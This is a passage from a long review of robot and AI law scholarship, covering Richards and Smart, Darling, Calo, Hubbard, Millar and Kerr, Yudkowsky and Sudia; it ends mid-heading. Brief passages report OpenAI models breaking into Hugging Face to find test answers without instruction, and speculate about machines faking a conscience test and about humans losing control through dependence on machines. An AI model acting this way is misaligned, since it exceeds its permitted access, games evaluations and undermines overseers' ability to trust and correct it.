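Richards and Smart called this mistake the "android fallacy". It includes the belief that a robot shaped like a human differs in some important way from one that is not. Burkert warns that the more human a robot seems, the more readily people will credit it with free will, and the less they will hold its designers responsible. Engineers encourage the mistake by the way they talk. Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* quotes a passage in which Richards and Smart note that research labs call cameras "eyes" and say that robots are "scared" of obstacles. Richards and Smart wanted laws to depend on what a robot does, not on how it looks.

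This is good advice for ordinary accidents. Suppose a hospital has two delivery robots with the same motors, sensors and software. One is a plain cart, and the other has a face and apologises when it bumps into things. Each knocks over a patient because its designer put a sensor in the wrong place. A jury might feel that the apologetic robot had done its best and go easier on its maker. But the patients have the same injuries for the same reason, so the maker should pay both the same compensation.

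Smart went further and said that robots would always be tools, and that he was wary of thinking of one as anything but "a really, really fancy hammer". The comparison works less well for very autonomous systems, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. A court can ask who swung a hammer, but apparently nobody told the models to attack. Explaining the attack by their goal, which was to find the answers to a test, is more useful because it suggests what the next developer should guard against. Chopra and White had recommended explaining programs this way.

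Richards and Smart could accept such explanations as long as nobody used them to excuse OpenAI. The most durable part of their argument is that a machine's apparent independence should not relieve its makers of responsibility. Chesterman's 2026 chapter on superintelligence still uses the android fallacy, which he describes as the temptation to see moral agency in any system that behaves socially.

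Their argument from determinism is weaker. They wrote that a robot given the same inputs will always produce the same outputs, but never receives exactly the same inputs twice. A change of half a degree in temperature may alter what it does, and people who don't notice the change may think the robot has made a free choice. *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)* (Smart and Richards, 2015) later described the fallacy as thinking of robots, however sophisticated, as anything other than deterministic machines.

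But determinism does not distinguish robots from people, since human decisions have physical causes too, as Solum had pointed out. One Slashdot reader made this objection by copying the passage and replacing "robot" with "person". A deterministic machine can also be unpredictable. If its designer cannot work out in advance what it will do, a court gains little from knowing that it would do the same thing again in identical conditions. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo argues that judges will have to revisit the idea that robots are incapable of discretion.

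A robot's shape may sometimes matter too. In "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw", Calo considers a vandal who attacks a human-looking robot and accidentally injures a bystander. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, someone who tries to hit one person but hits another is treated as having meant to hit the second. Calo suggests that the case for applying this doctrine is stronger here than if the vandal had been attacking a wall. His reason is that someone willing to beat a thing that looks human may be more dangerous to people, whether or not the robot has a mind.

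### Kate Darling's case for protecting robots

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested in her conference paper "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots" that the law might one day protect companion robots from abuse, as it protects animals. She based this proposal on people's reactions to lifelike machines. She did not think robots had feelings or soon would, and she considered legal debates about robots with human-like minds premature.

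Her evidence was that people become attached to machines even when they know how the machines work. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012), an article based on the paper, describes a US military test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. The robot had six legs, like a stick insect, and lost one with each explosion. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he could not bear to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the test inhumane. Some owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, put it out of the room while they undressed. When videos of people "torturing" a toy dinosaur called Pleo appeared online, some viewers were amused and others accused the makers of horrible cruelty.

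Darling later ran a workshop in which she encouraged legal scholars to bond with six Pleos and then asked them to destroy one. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, reports that the scholars were horrified and gave in only after she threatened to destroy all six. The workshop was a vivid demonstration but a weak experiment, because it had no comparison group and people may hesitate to smash any expensive toy in front of colleagues. Darling called for more experimental research on how people bond with robots.

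Her analogy with animals depends on the claim that animal-protection laws follow human sympathy more closely than biology. Many Americans object strongly to eating horses but not cows, although no biological difference between the animals explains this. Few people supported early campaigns to save the whales until the public heard recordings of whale songs. Animal-protection laws also do more than protect property, because they forbid a farmer to mistreat his own chickens. A law protecting social robots would similarly restrict what owners could do to their own robots.

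Darling's analogy between robots and animals is weaker than she made it sound. Sympathy may explain why the law protects horses better than cows, but most people would still say that cruelty to a horse is wrong because it hurts the horse. Current robots feel nothing, and support for laws protecting horses would probably fall if scientists proved the same of horses.

Darling anticipated the objection that robots do not suffer, and gave two reasons for protecting them that do not depend on suffering. One was the democratic argument that legislators have some reason to pass such a law if enough people want it, and that people may act on their own if legislators ignore their strong feelings. The other came from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. A small child who kicks a lifelike robot might go on to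 kick the cat, and a child who loves a robot might be traumatised by seeing older children torture it.

The Kantian reason depends on a factual prediction, that abusing robots makes people crueller or at least that protecting robots makes them kinder. Darling mentioned in a 2013 talk that some US states look for child abuse in households after a report of animal abuse. That practice suggests that people who hurt animals are more likely to hurt children, but it does not show that hurting animals causes them to. A person who smashes a toy dinosaur may also know that, unlike an animal, it feels nothing.

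At the same talk, the lawyer Andy Sellars objected that Darling's experiment might have worked with stuffed animals, and nobody proposes a law against torturing those. Darling replied that, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. Darling's article explains that a child decides when to pretend a doll is sad, whereas a robot that demands attention can draw the child in without such a decision. This is a good answer for children but less convincing for adults, and Darling did not apply it consistently. When another audience member admitted that as a teenager he had blown up Furbies, the talking toys, she forgave him on the grounds that Furbies are annoying.

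Jessa Lingel, a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether robots should then have labour rights too. Darling answered that rights should depend on needs, and that there was no evidence robots minded long hours. But there was no evidence they minded torture either. Lingel pointed out that Kant's argument could also apply to work, since people who treat robot workers badly might learn to treat human workers badly.

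A law would also have to define mistreatment and even death for a machine whose owner can switch it off or replace its parts. Darling tentatively defined a social robot as a physical object that acts with some autonomy and is designed to interact socially with people. She noticed that this would leave out the military robots that soldiers grow fond of, including the mine-clearer. In extracts from her paper in Barnold Law's *Silicon Rights* (2012), she also mentions the risk that companies might exploit people's attachment to robots. Legal protection could make this worse. If a company sold a robot pet that whimpered when its owner stopped paying for a subscription, both the whimpering and the law could deter the owner from getting rid of it.

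Darling agreed with Richards and Smart that robots were nothing like people inside, so her proposal is not quite an example of the android fallacy. They disagreed about whether the law should take account of how robots look and behave. Form is hard to separate from function in a companion robot such as Paro, a robotic seal that nursing homes use because patients respond to it as if it were alive.

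In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Yale law professor Jack Balkin expected people to treat the same robot as a person for some purposes and an object for others, often opportunistically. For example, a company could advertise its robot as a friend and then, after an accident, tell the court it was an appliance.

### Software without a body

Richards and Smart's definition covers a robot vacuum cleaner, which *Social Robots and Society* uses as an example of a robot with very limited AI. Language models can write software and pass for a person in conversation, but the definition excludes them because they have no body. Most advanced AI has also lacked a body. The call for papers suggested the differences between "virtual and physical robots" as a topic, but judging by the titles, no paper was about them.

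It made sense to concentrate on bodies in 2012, because a robot can injure someone directly and victims of physical injury generally find it easier to sue than people who have only lost money. But software can also act on the world through other machines. Karnow's imaginary Alef flew planes, and his 1996 registry charged extra for agents that could reach a power grid. It is hard to say whether such a program has "physical agency". Counting it would bring a great deal of ordinary industrial software into the definition, while excluding it would leave out a program that could hurt far more people than a robot butler.

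The android fallacy can also apply to software without a body. When Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, it was inviting the tribunal to make the mistake that Richards and Smart had described. A law that applied only to robots, as they defined them, would not have covered the chatbot.

Darling's definition also required a body, partly because she thought people bond more strongly with physical things than with images on a screen. That may be true, but Eliza's users grew attached to lines of text in the 1960s. Grossman's report from the conference mentions a recent television comedy in which a man dates Siri, the voice assistant on his phone. If the law should protect a robot because people love it, it is not obvious why it should exclude a program that people love as much.

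### *Robot Law*

The conference became an annual event. Its most lasting product is *Robot Law*, a book edited by Calo, Froomkin and Ian Kerr and published by Edward Elgar in 2016. Nine of its 14 chapters correspond to presentations from 2012. They include the papers by Richards and Smart and by Hubbard, one by Jason Millar and Kerr on handing decisions to expert robots, and Darling's, with "Legal Rights" in the title changed to "Legal Protection". Karnow, whose subject had shifted from software agents to robots with bodies, contributed his 2013 chapter on "embodied machine intelligence".

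A second volume, again drawn mostly from We Robot contributors, followed in 2025, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). By then Darling had written a book, *The New Breed*, which argues, according to Corbyn's *AI ethicist Kate Darling*, that people should think about both robots and AI as they think about animals. The new volume includes a chapter by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead", that takes the opposite side on robot rights. The post *Robot Law II is Now Available! (In Hardback)* (2025) calls the chapter "terrific" and offers it as a free sample.

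## Liability, open platforms and handing decisions to machines: robot law in 2011 and 2012

In *Open Robotics*, published a year before We Robot, Ryan Calo (2011) worried that fear of lawsuits would push companies towards robots that do only one thing. He wanted the United States to have a thriving market in household robots, and thought this might require a modest change in liability law. He left the subject of robot rights to other scholars.

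### Why makers of open robots might face more lawsuits

The Roomba vacuum cleaner is what Calo called a closed robot. It has one job and runs only its manufacturer's software, and its owner is not meant to rebuild it. An open robot has no fixed job, and its owner can install anyone's software and attach new parts. Calo compared open robots to personal computers, which succeeded partly because outsiders kept inventing uses for them. He expected slower progress if every new task required a new machine from one company.

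But a robot, unlike a personal computer, can break somebody's arm. A student whose word processor freezes and loses a term paper can't sue Microsoft, because US courts usually leave purely financial losses to the sales contract, in which software companies promise very little. Courts do not apply that limit to physical injuries. The computers that had led to successful injury claims, such as those controlling radiation machines, were closed systems with one job. Calo thought open robots were arguably the first products to be both open and able to injure people.

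Manufacturers of open robots would also lose some of the usual defences. If a Roomba damages a pet's tail during normal cleaning, its manufacturer may have to pay. But some owners dressed a Roomba as a frog and re-enacted *Frogger*, a video game about crossing a busy road. If that had caused an accident, the manufacturer could have argued that the owner had misused or altered the product. The manufacturer of an open robot could not argue this, because no use of the robot counts as misuse and it is sold for owners to alter. Arguing that the accident was unforeseeable would also be risky, since a court may ask only whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that general kind of harm. And it might be impossible to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or an app caused the accident.

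Karnow had feared in 1996 that victims would lose such cases. Calo worried more that manufacturers would have to keep fighting them, often against elderly or disabled plaintiffs who would have a jury's sympathy. Nobody knew which side would win, and that uncertainty was enough for his argument, because investors who can't predict the cost of lawsuits may prefer a closed robot. This was only a prediction, since no court had yet decided a case about an injury from a general-purpose robot. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Robotics as Social and Legal Policy*, a response to Calo, quotes a friend of the writer who dismissed the legal questions about robots as "just regular old tort law".

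### Immunity for the robot's maker

Calo (2009), in *Robotics & The Law*, had already denied wanting total immunity for manufacturers, which would remove a reason to build safe robots. In 2011 he proposed that Congress block lawsuits against the maker of an open robot when the injury resulted from one of three things:

- the use to which the owner put the robot
- software from somebody other than the manufacturer
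- hardware that the owner had added or changed.

Under Calo's proposal, if an owner installed another company's gardening app and the robot broke the neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the robot's manufacturer. The neighbour could still sue the owner and perhaps the app's developer. Calo thought developers could usually predict how people would use their programs, so they did not necessarily need immunity. The manufacturer would remain liable if the robot was unmodified and running its own software, or if careless design of the robot had caused all the damage.

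Calo modeled his proposed immunity on a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post and a 2005 law that protects gun makers. The gun makers' immunity covers criminal or unlawful misuse, and Calo's would also cover ordinary, lawful use.

The weakest part of the proposal is the burden of proof. Calo would presume that the manufacturer was not liable unless the victim could show that the problem clearly lay in the robot's design. But he worried about lawsuits because the cause of a problem would often be extremely hard to find. A victim who could not find it would lose, even if the robot's design was to blame.

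Calo proposed encouraging or requiring owners to carry insurance so that victims could be compensated. The amount would depend on the robot's strength, mobility, autonomy and use, so a robot security guard would need more cover than a robot companion. These factors are a better basis for pricing than intelligence, on which Karnow's registry would have based its charges. An owner could still insure a harmless robot and later attach a dangerous part, but Calo thought such flaws were tolerable because personal robots "generally lack the capacity for devastation".

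That assumption is reasonable for a robot that folds laundry. But a developer who publishes an AI model's files for anyone to modify has also released an open platform, and a sufficiently capable model might help someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people. The user's insurance would cover almost none of that loss, and immunity would protect the developer, who might have been the only party able to prevent it.

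In a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Calo also proposed a federal robotics commission, because agencies were each dealing with robots without enough expertise. When drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating by themselves, for example, the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA for help. The commission would have funded research, advised agencies and lawmakers, and filed briefs in court cases.

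The commission would not have made rules, at least at first. Unlike Posner's proposed board, it also could not have stopped a dangerous project, so it would have been of little direct use against a reckless AGI developer. But it could have brought engineers who understood the technology into government before Congress decided what to ban.

### Hubbard's defence of ordinary liability law

F. Patrick Hubbard, who had written about the computer that refused to be property, discussed more ordinary robots in his paper for the We Robot conference. There, and later in *Sophisticated Robots* (2015), he concluded that existing law struck a fair and efficient balance between physical safety and innovation, and that neither special immunity for manufacturers nor a compensation fund in place of lawsuits was necessary.

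The balance comes mainly from how the law treats defects. *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”* (Blackman, 2012) contains Blackman's live notes on Samir Chopra's presentation of the paper. The notes distinguish a coding mistake, for which the manufacturer is strictly liable, from a poor design, which a court judges by comparing costs and benefits.

An invented example illustrates the second test. A company sells 10,000 delivery robots without a sensor that would have cost $50 each, or $500,000 in all. If the sensor would have prevented 20 injuries costing $40,000 each, the company saved $500,000 by omitting it but caused $800,000 of harm, and a court can call the design defective. If the sensor would have prevented only five injuries, costing $200,000 in all, the company is not liable for leaving it out. The test therefore gives the company a reason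 to add safety features that are worth their cost, without requiring the robot to be perfectly safe.

Both alternatives would weaken that incentive. Under Calo's immunity, the company might escape liability for leaving out the sensor whenever someone else's app had also contributed to the accident. A compensation fund would pay all the victims, including the five who would get nothing under ordinary law, but the company would have no financial reason to fit the sensor unless the fund charged more for robots without it. The fund's administrators would then have to weigh the same costs and benefits as the court, though they could do so before anyone was hurt.

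Chopra reported on his blog that Hubbard thought "emergent behavior", which arises from the way many parts or robots interact, would lead to changes in tort doctrine. Chopra asked how a court should recognise such behaviour. Emergent behaviour also makes the cost-benefit test hard to apply. If a hundred delivery robots from five companies block a fire exit together, although each would have behaved sensibly alone, it is unclear whose design a court should examine or what a better one would have been.

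Blackman's notes mention several ways legislatures might respond. Victims might ask for a lighter burden of proof, robots might need licences, and Congress might set federal safety standards that override state law, although the industry could then gain too much influence over the agency that wrote them. A later economic study, *Liability for robots I*, moves further from existing law and favours a mixture of negligence and strict liability for manufacturers. It starts by observing that the economics of tort law assumes a human injurer and victim, and that this is becoming less true.

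Hubbard's argument works for more intelligent machines as long as somebody can pay for the injuries. Shavell's point about ability to pay counts against it when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns, however intelligent the machine is.

### When a doctor and a machine disagree

Calo and Hubbard asked who should pay after a robot hurts someone. Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, asked the earlier question of whether a human should be able to overrule a machine that usually gets better results. They used "relinquishment" to mean giving up control to machines, whereas Bill Joy had used it to mean giving up dangerous research.

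Millar and Kerr's main example was IBM's Watson, which the company was adapting for medicine after it won *Jeopardy!*. Its programmers understood the code but could not predict its answers. Millar and Kerr compared this to human expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins had found that scientists often can't repeat an experiment from the published instructions and have to work alongside somebody who has done it. Experts know things they can't write down as rules, and Millar and Kerr thought Watson had, in a weak sense, similar knowledge. They therefore disagreed with Richards and Smart that such a machine was only a tool.

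Their definition of an expert robot, however, required strong evidence that the robot consistently performs a well-defined set of tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. Watson's quiz win was not evidence of skill in medicine, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022 after disappointing results.

Suppose a machine does meet the definition, and a woman arrives at a hospital with sudden chest pain. The doctor thinks a clot is blocking an artery in her heart and wants to give her a drug to dissolve it. The machine's diagnosis is a tear in the aorta, and if that is right, the drug could kill her. There is no time to run more tests or properly examine the machine's reasons.

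Millar and Kerr argue that doctors should choose the treatment that the best evidence favours, as a pharmacist recommends the medicine that works best for a fever. A doctor may feel that her diagnosis is clearly right, but people on both sides of an expert disagreement often feel that way. In their view, the machine's better record is the most useful evidence available, so the hospital should follow the machine. On this reasoning, a doctor who overrules it and saves the patient has been lucky, because she had no good reason to expect to be right.

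The argument also applies when the machine turns out to be wrong, since the hospital can say that it followed the more reliable expert. A doctor who wrongly overruled the machine would have much more trouble explaining herself.

At the end of the chapter, Millar and Kerr imagine a machine that is right nine times out of ten and a human who is right seven times. These can't be the scores for disagreements alone, because two experts who disagree cannot both be right. Suppose instead that the scores cover 100 patients, each with one of two possible conditions, and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's:

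| Who is right | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both | 63 |
| Only the machine | 27 |
| Only the doctor | 7 |
| Neither | 3 |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 34 patients, and the machine is right about 27 of them. Always following the machine gives 90 patients the right treatment, while always following the doctor gives it to 70. These figures support Millar and Kerr, but the best possible result is 97. To reach it, the doctor would have to overrule the machine only in the seven cases where the doctor is right.

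The hospital might help her find some of those cases by recording every disagreement and the doctor's reason for it. If doctors usually turned out to be right when they had noticed something missing from the machine's data, such as a fresh bruise, overruling it for that reason would have a good record and no longer be a matter of luck. Millar and Kerr are right that a doctor should not have a general power to overrule a better machine, but their argument does not rule out a limited power based on such records.

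### Following advice that nobody can explain

If the patient dies, her family may sue. Other doctors can testify about whether a human doctor's reasoning was sound, but perhaps nobody can explain the reasoning behind a machine's diagnosis, and the hospital can point only to the machine's past results. Millar and Kerr called this a paradox, because the hospital trusted the machine out of respect for evidence but has no evidence about why this patient received the wrong treatment.

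Ordinary product liability may not help the family either, because the machine may have worked as its designers intended, with no faulty line of code to find. This is a problem for Hubbard's defence of existing law, which depends on courts being able to identify a defect. One response would be to allow only machines that can explain their decisions. Millar and Kerr worried that such a rule would prevent people from using machines that could do a lot of good, and they left the question of liability open.

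Millar and Kerr's argument applies more directly to machines more capable than people than the others in this group of papers do. Like Joy's essay, their paper quoted a warning by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Millar and Kerr did not predict his extreme outcome, but they thought his basic logic was neither far-off nor far-fetched. Such dependence can develop without anyone seizing power, because a hospital, a bank and an army can each hand over one decision at a time, with good evidence for each.

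But past results are poor evidence about rare disasters. If a machine makes 3,000 decisions without a catastrophe, that shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,000 per decision. Showing that the chance is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million decisions without a catastrophe, and one could happen along the way. The calculation also assumes that future decisions will be like past ones, which is doubtful if the machine keeps learning or gains new powers. And a society that permanently lost control of a machine could not learn from the mistake and try again, as a hospital can after a wrong diagnosis.

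Millar and Kerr also treated each decision in isolation. Unlike doctors, who make different mistakes, ten thousand copies of a machine may all make the same one. If doctors stop making diagnoses, they may also lose the skill needed to notice that shared mistake. These are reasons to keep people involved even when the machine is better on average. Millar and Kerr admitted that they had given little thought to how people might keep control, or why that might be good.

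### Hall and Asaro on machine agency

Of the speakers at We Robot, Josh Storrs Hall had the clearest connection to the AGI-risk writers. He had spoken about revising Asimov's laws at the 2007 Singularity Summit, as Singularity News' *Revising Asimov’s Three Laws* (2007) reports. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall*, his book *Beyond AI* is about how strong AI may arrive soon and why it would be desirable to give it a conscience.

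Hall's conference paper was "Machine Agency: a Philosophical and Technological Roadmap". In a 2006 lecture, *Ethics for Machines*, he had already distinguished artificial skill from true AI. He said that what people called artificial intelligence was really skill that human programmers had put into the machine, so the programmer was the responsible moral agent. He said a true AI would have interests of its own and a motive to improve its own ideas.

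The philosopher Peter Asaro was the discussant for Hall's paper. On another panel, reported in Stanford CIS's *Will Science Fiction Become the New Reality?*, he said that machines are not legal or moral agents, and that giving them rights or responsibilities they don't deserve could cause problems for society. Both men's views would have left people responsible for the programs of 2006. The two differ about the machine Hall expected to come next. If it had its own interests and could rewrite its own ideas, its programmers might no longer control what it did. Asaro's later paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, treats liability as a central ethical issue for regulators as artificial agents become more autonomous.

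A conscience would have to work before the machine hurt anybody, so it could in principle protect people from harm too large to compensate. Neither Calo's insurance nor Hubbard's lawsuits could do that. But a law requiring a conscience would need a test for one, and a machine with its own interests might learn to pass the test without having one.

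## What writers on AGI risk said about law, 2001 to 2013

Like Hall, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wanted machines to have something like a conscience, but he did not think a law could require one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) spends about 200 pages on how programmers might build a machine that wants to help people. A short chapter near the end marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and gives a plus sign to "selective support", which means picking the technology you prefer and trying to speed it up.

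At the end of the passage on regulation, in section 4.2 of the original web version, Yudkowsky wrote that if anybody launched an effort to get Congress to enforce rules for AI, he "would expect the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable."

### Rules that sound safe

He had heard many proposals to make some feature of an AI's design compulsory, always an "unbreakable" or "absolute" one, such as a version of Asimov's laws that the machine could not override. He thought people liked such rules because they sounded absolute, and that Congress would choose them for the same reason. But such rules treat the machine as an enemy to restrain, and he believed that once a machine able to rewrite itself has stopped wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost. He favoured an AI that treats its programmers' instructions as evidence about what is good, so that it can correct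 their mistakes. He expected legislators to see this as a loophole and close it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance. Under one nanotechnology guideline, a self-copying device should encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether programmers were honest with themselves about their reasons when they taught an AI what to value. He compared a friendliness law to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in self-contained parts). Someone who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He concluded that no law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a friendly AI.

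Few laws guarantee anything. A driving test is worth having because it stops some dangerous drivers, even though it lets others through. Yudkowsky's standard makes more sense if a single failure would kill everyone, but even then a rule that halved the chance of failure would be valuable.

He was no keener on review boards. He argued that a board would help only if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, and if that benefit outweighed the chaos it caused in all the others. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. This assumes that the main danger is a lack of intelligence. But a company may understand a safety test and still skip it to release a product sooner, and a board of less brilliant people with nothing to sell could insist on the test.

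Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to this part of the institute's thinking. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) quoted the sentence about Congress and called the neglect of politics "a fundamental error". Later that month Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Yudkowsky said every supporter of AI regulation had so far failed to do this. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that he wanted regulation because AI would probably be unsafe without it, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

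Hibbard's reply does not meet the challenge, because a danger can be serious even if a government cannot reduce it. But legislatures usually start with less than the challenge requires. Congress often gives an agency a goal and leaves it to work out the detailed rules, as Scherer later recommended for AI. Neither Hibbard nor his challenger discussed what such an agency might look like in these exchanges.

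### Building friendly AI first

Yudkowsky's hostility to regulation is easier to understand given the institute's plan, which was to build a friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. A small team could start on this at once, without a majority in Congress. He pointed out that selective support does some good from the first supporter, whereas regulation and relinquishment achieve nothing until their supporters have enough political power.

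The plan also depended on friendly AI arriving soon after computers became powerful enough for AI at all. Yudkowsky argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but do not make it easier to build a friendly one. If computers kept improving while a law held back research on friendliness, building an AI would take less and less talent, until any good programmer could do it or an AI appeared by accident. He also argued that if a government outlawed the research, the leading project would probably belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety.

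He expected safety work to add little to a project's development time. By his estimate, even a rushed project would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. He made an exception for a world with vastly more computing power, where developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it. In that world, he thought, a project that cheated on safety would win, and humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

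He used a comparison to explain why people prefer relinquishment anyway. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction, while another is certain to lead to a 20% risk. The first carries a total risk of about 86%, more than four times as much, but people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may choose it because it seems to offer a way to avoid the risk entirely. The figures are invented, and the comparison applies to AI only if a failed attempt at relinquishment makes matters that much worse.

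Yudkowsky thought that if the team succeeded, its friendly AI might well become a "Sysop", short for system operator, which would run the solar system roughly as an operating system runs a computer. People could do as they liked with their own property, but any attempt to turn it into a weapon against a neighbour would fail. The Sysop would also stop anyone from building a machine to torture or conquer others. Yudkowsky had rejected a worldwide ban because no government could enforce one, and under his plan a machine would do the enforcing.

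Yudkowsky also objected to regulation on ethical grounds. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person says it. A team that builds a Sysop seems open to the same objection. He answered that the programmers would have no special power, because a friendly AI would not obey them more than anyone else and would decide for itself whether a Sysop was a good idea. But everyone else would still have to live with the team's work, including its mistakes, without having agreed to it.

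McGinnis replied to the institute in 2010 that friendly AI might lose the race without public money. The institute's circle continued to consider a private effort. Muehlhauser's 2012 series *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists forming a Friendly AI team among its strategies, along with raising awareness and studying how to confine an AGI. He also observes that nobody can try out several intelligence explosions to see which policy works best.

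### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) gave law a slightly larger role in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the same book in which Posner explained inverse cost-benefit analysis again. It sorts strategies by how many people have to go along with them:

- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses.
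- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters, legislators or countries.
- A **local** strategy needs one team with enough talent and money for a particular task.

Yudkowsky argued that a small group can speed up a good technology (a local strategy), but slowing down a dangerous one requires most people to cooperate (a majoritarian strategy), and halting one altogether tends to require everyone (a unanimous strategy). He thought unanimous strategies were hopeless. Majoritarian ones sometimes work, but they take decades and many people's whole working lives, and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than pushing through a global political change.

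Which strategy could work depends on facts about AI that nobody can vote on. Yudkowsky described four possible situations. He discussed legislation only for the first, and the last column works out what the others would imply:

| Situation | Who has to get it right | What legislation could do |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can contain the rest | Most developers | Raise the share of developers who are careful |
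| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI plus human institutions can hold off the others | One team, at some point | Help, but it may not be necessary |
| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or protect it if it is friendly | The first team, on its first try | Help only if it reaches that team in time |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity, and no friendly AI can prevent it | Everybody, forever | Help only if nobody ever breaks the law |

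For the first situation, he suggested that a law might require researchers to publish their strategies for keeping AI friendly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. Such a law would not prevent every mistake, but it might be enough if most AIs turned out friendly. He gave both examples in part of one sentence, and did not say which body would read the strategies or how large the penalties should be. Elsewhere in the chapter he treated regulators mainly as an obstacle, because he feared they would not approve experiments to make people more intelligent.

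Yudkowsky thought the third situation was the most likely, because he expected an AI's intelligence to jump suddenly once it could improve itself. He also argued for preparing for it even if he was wrong. If AI improves slowly, a team that has worked out how to make the first AI friendly can teach everyone else. If it improves suddenly, a movement that planned on decades of gradual lawmaking has no other plan. This is a good reason to do the technical research early, but a weaker reason not to work on legislation at the same time, unless the same few people have to do both.

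The classification also obscures how much a ban's chance of success depends on the number of people able to build the machine. Suppose each builder has a 99% chance of obeying a ban, independently of the others. With five builders, the chance that all of them obey is 95%. With 100 it is about 37%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. All three bans are "unanimous" in Yudkowsky's sense, but the one with five builders might be worth attempting. In 2008 it was reasonable to expect many builders, but today's leading models cost so much that the present situation is closer to the five-builder case.

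### Sudia's road to citizenship

Frank Sudia had a law degree and had worked on technical and legal standards for digital signatures. He called machines with far more knowledge and reasoning power than people "artilects", short for artificial intellects. Sudia (2001), in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, argued that existing law could absorb them with little effort, because it had already absorbed companies. His plan has five steps:

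1. **Property.** Somebody owns the artilect, and the owner is bound by its contracts and pays for any harm it does.
2. **A company of its own.** The owners place the artilect in a separate company. It makes the everyday decisions, while a human board reviews unusual contracts and approves budgets. Through the company it can hold a bank account and bring lawsuits.
3. **A junior office.** The artilect becomes the company's secretary-treasurer.
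4. **Emancipation.** A legislature lets the artilect be the company's only officer and director. It must first have enough income, pass tests of social and legal competence, and obtain a certificate that it is stable and able to restrain itself. It might also buy out its shareholders.
5. **Voting, perhaps.** The artilect would need a basic civics education, a clear boundary between itself and other artilects, and an earned income of perhaps $10,000 or more.

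The fourth step matters most, and it requires very little legislation. Sudia relied on *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, an 1886 case that American lawyers treat as having given companies the equal protection of the laws. A company run entirely by an artilect would have those rights. He expected a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands to allow this first, for the fees, followed by a US state known for inventive business law, such as Delaware, Nevada or Utah. Utah has since barred legal personhood for AI. Brensing's 2026 plan for AI-run companies keeps a holding company under human control, so it stops at about the second step.

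Sudia said more about enforcement than Yudkowsky did. An artilect would have to show proof of insurance, as a driver does, show an audited net worth, or post a bond with the state treasurer. An artilect whose insurer cancelled its policy could lose its authority to do business. Regulatory commissions would check that artilects met technical standards and would handle complaints. In serious cases they could revoke an artilect's digital identity, freeze its assets, disconnect it from the network or switch it off.

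The last step conflicts with his own economics. Because copying an artilect costs almost nothing, he expected competition to push artilects' wages down towards the cost of keeping them running, which he put at under $1,200 a year. At that wage, hardly any would earn the $10,000 needed to vote. The few that did could lend money to copies of themselves to start businesses, and each copy would become a separate individual as its experiences diverged. Hubbard saw the same difficulty with copies ten years later and did not solve it either.

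Sudia and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a machine's motives matter. Sudia argued that the law judges people by their actions, not their thoughts, and already copes with many dangerous people. He accepted that a few artilects might plot against the state, but thought it could fine, reprogram or terminate them. Yudkowsky wanted to get a machine's motives right before it acted, because he did not expect people to have a second chance. Sudia's approach works only while the state is stronger than the offender. He assumed "meaningful arrangements for state security" and thought artilects were more likely to persuade people to have fewer children than to kill them. He added that human communities might then become "thematic zoo-cultural habitats", which did not seem to alarm him.

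He advised building a couple of artilects first, placing ordinary companies around them, and considering a new statute only years later, because early legal standards for digital signatures had caused confusion and may have delayed their use. This is sensible advice about commercial law, but it would be dangerous if the first artilect could do serious harm.

### Four legal proposals in the 2013 survey

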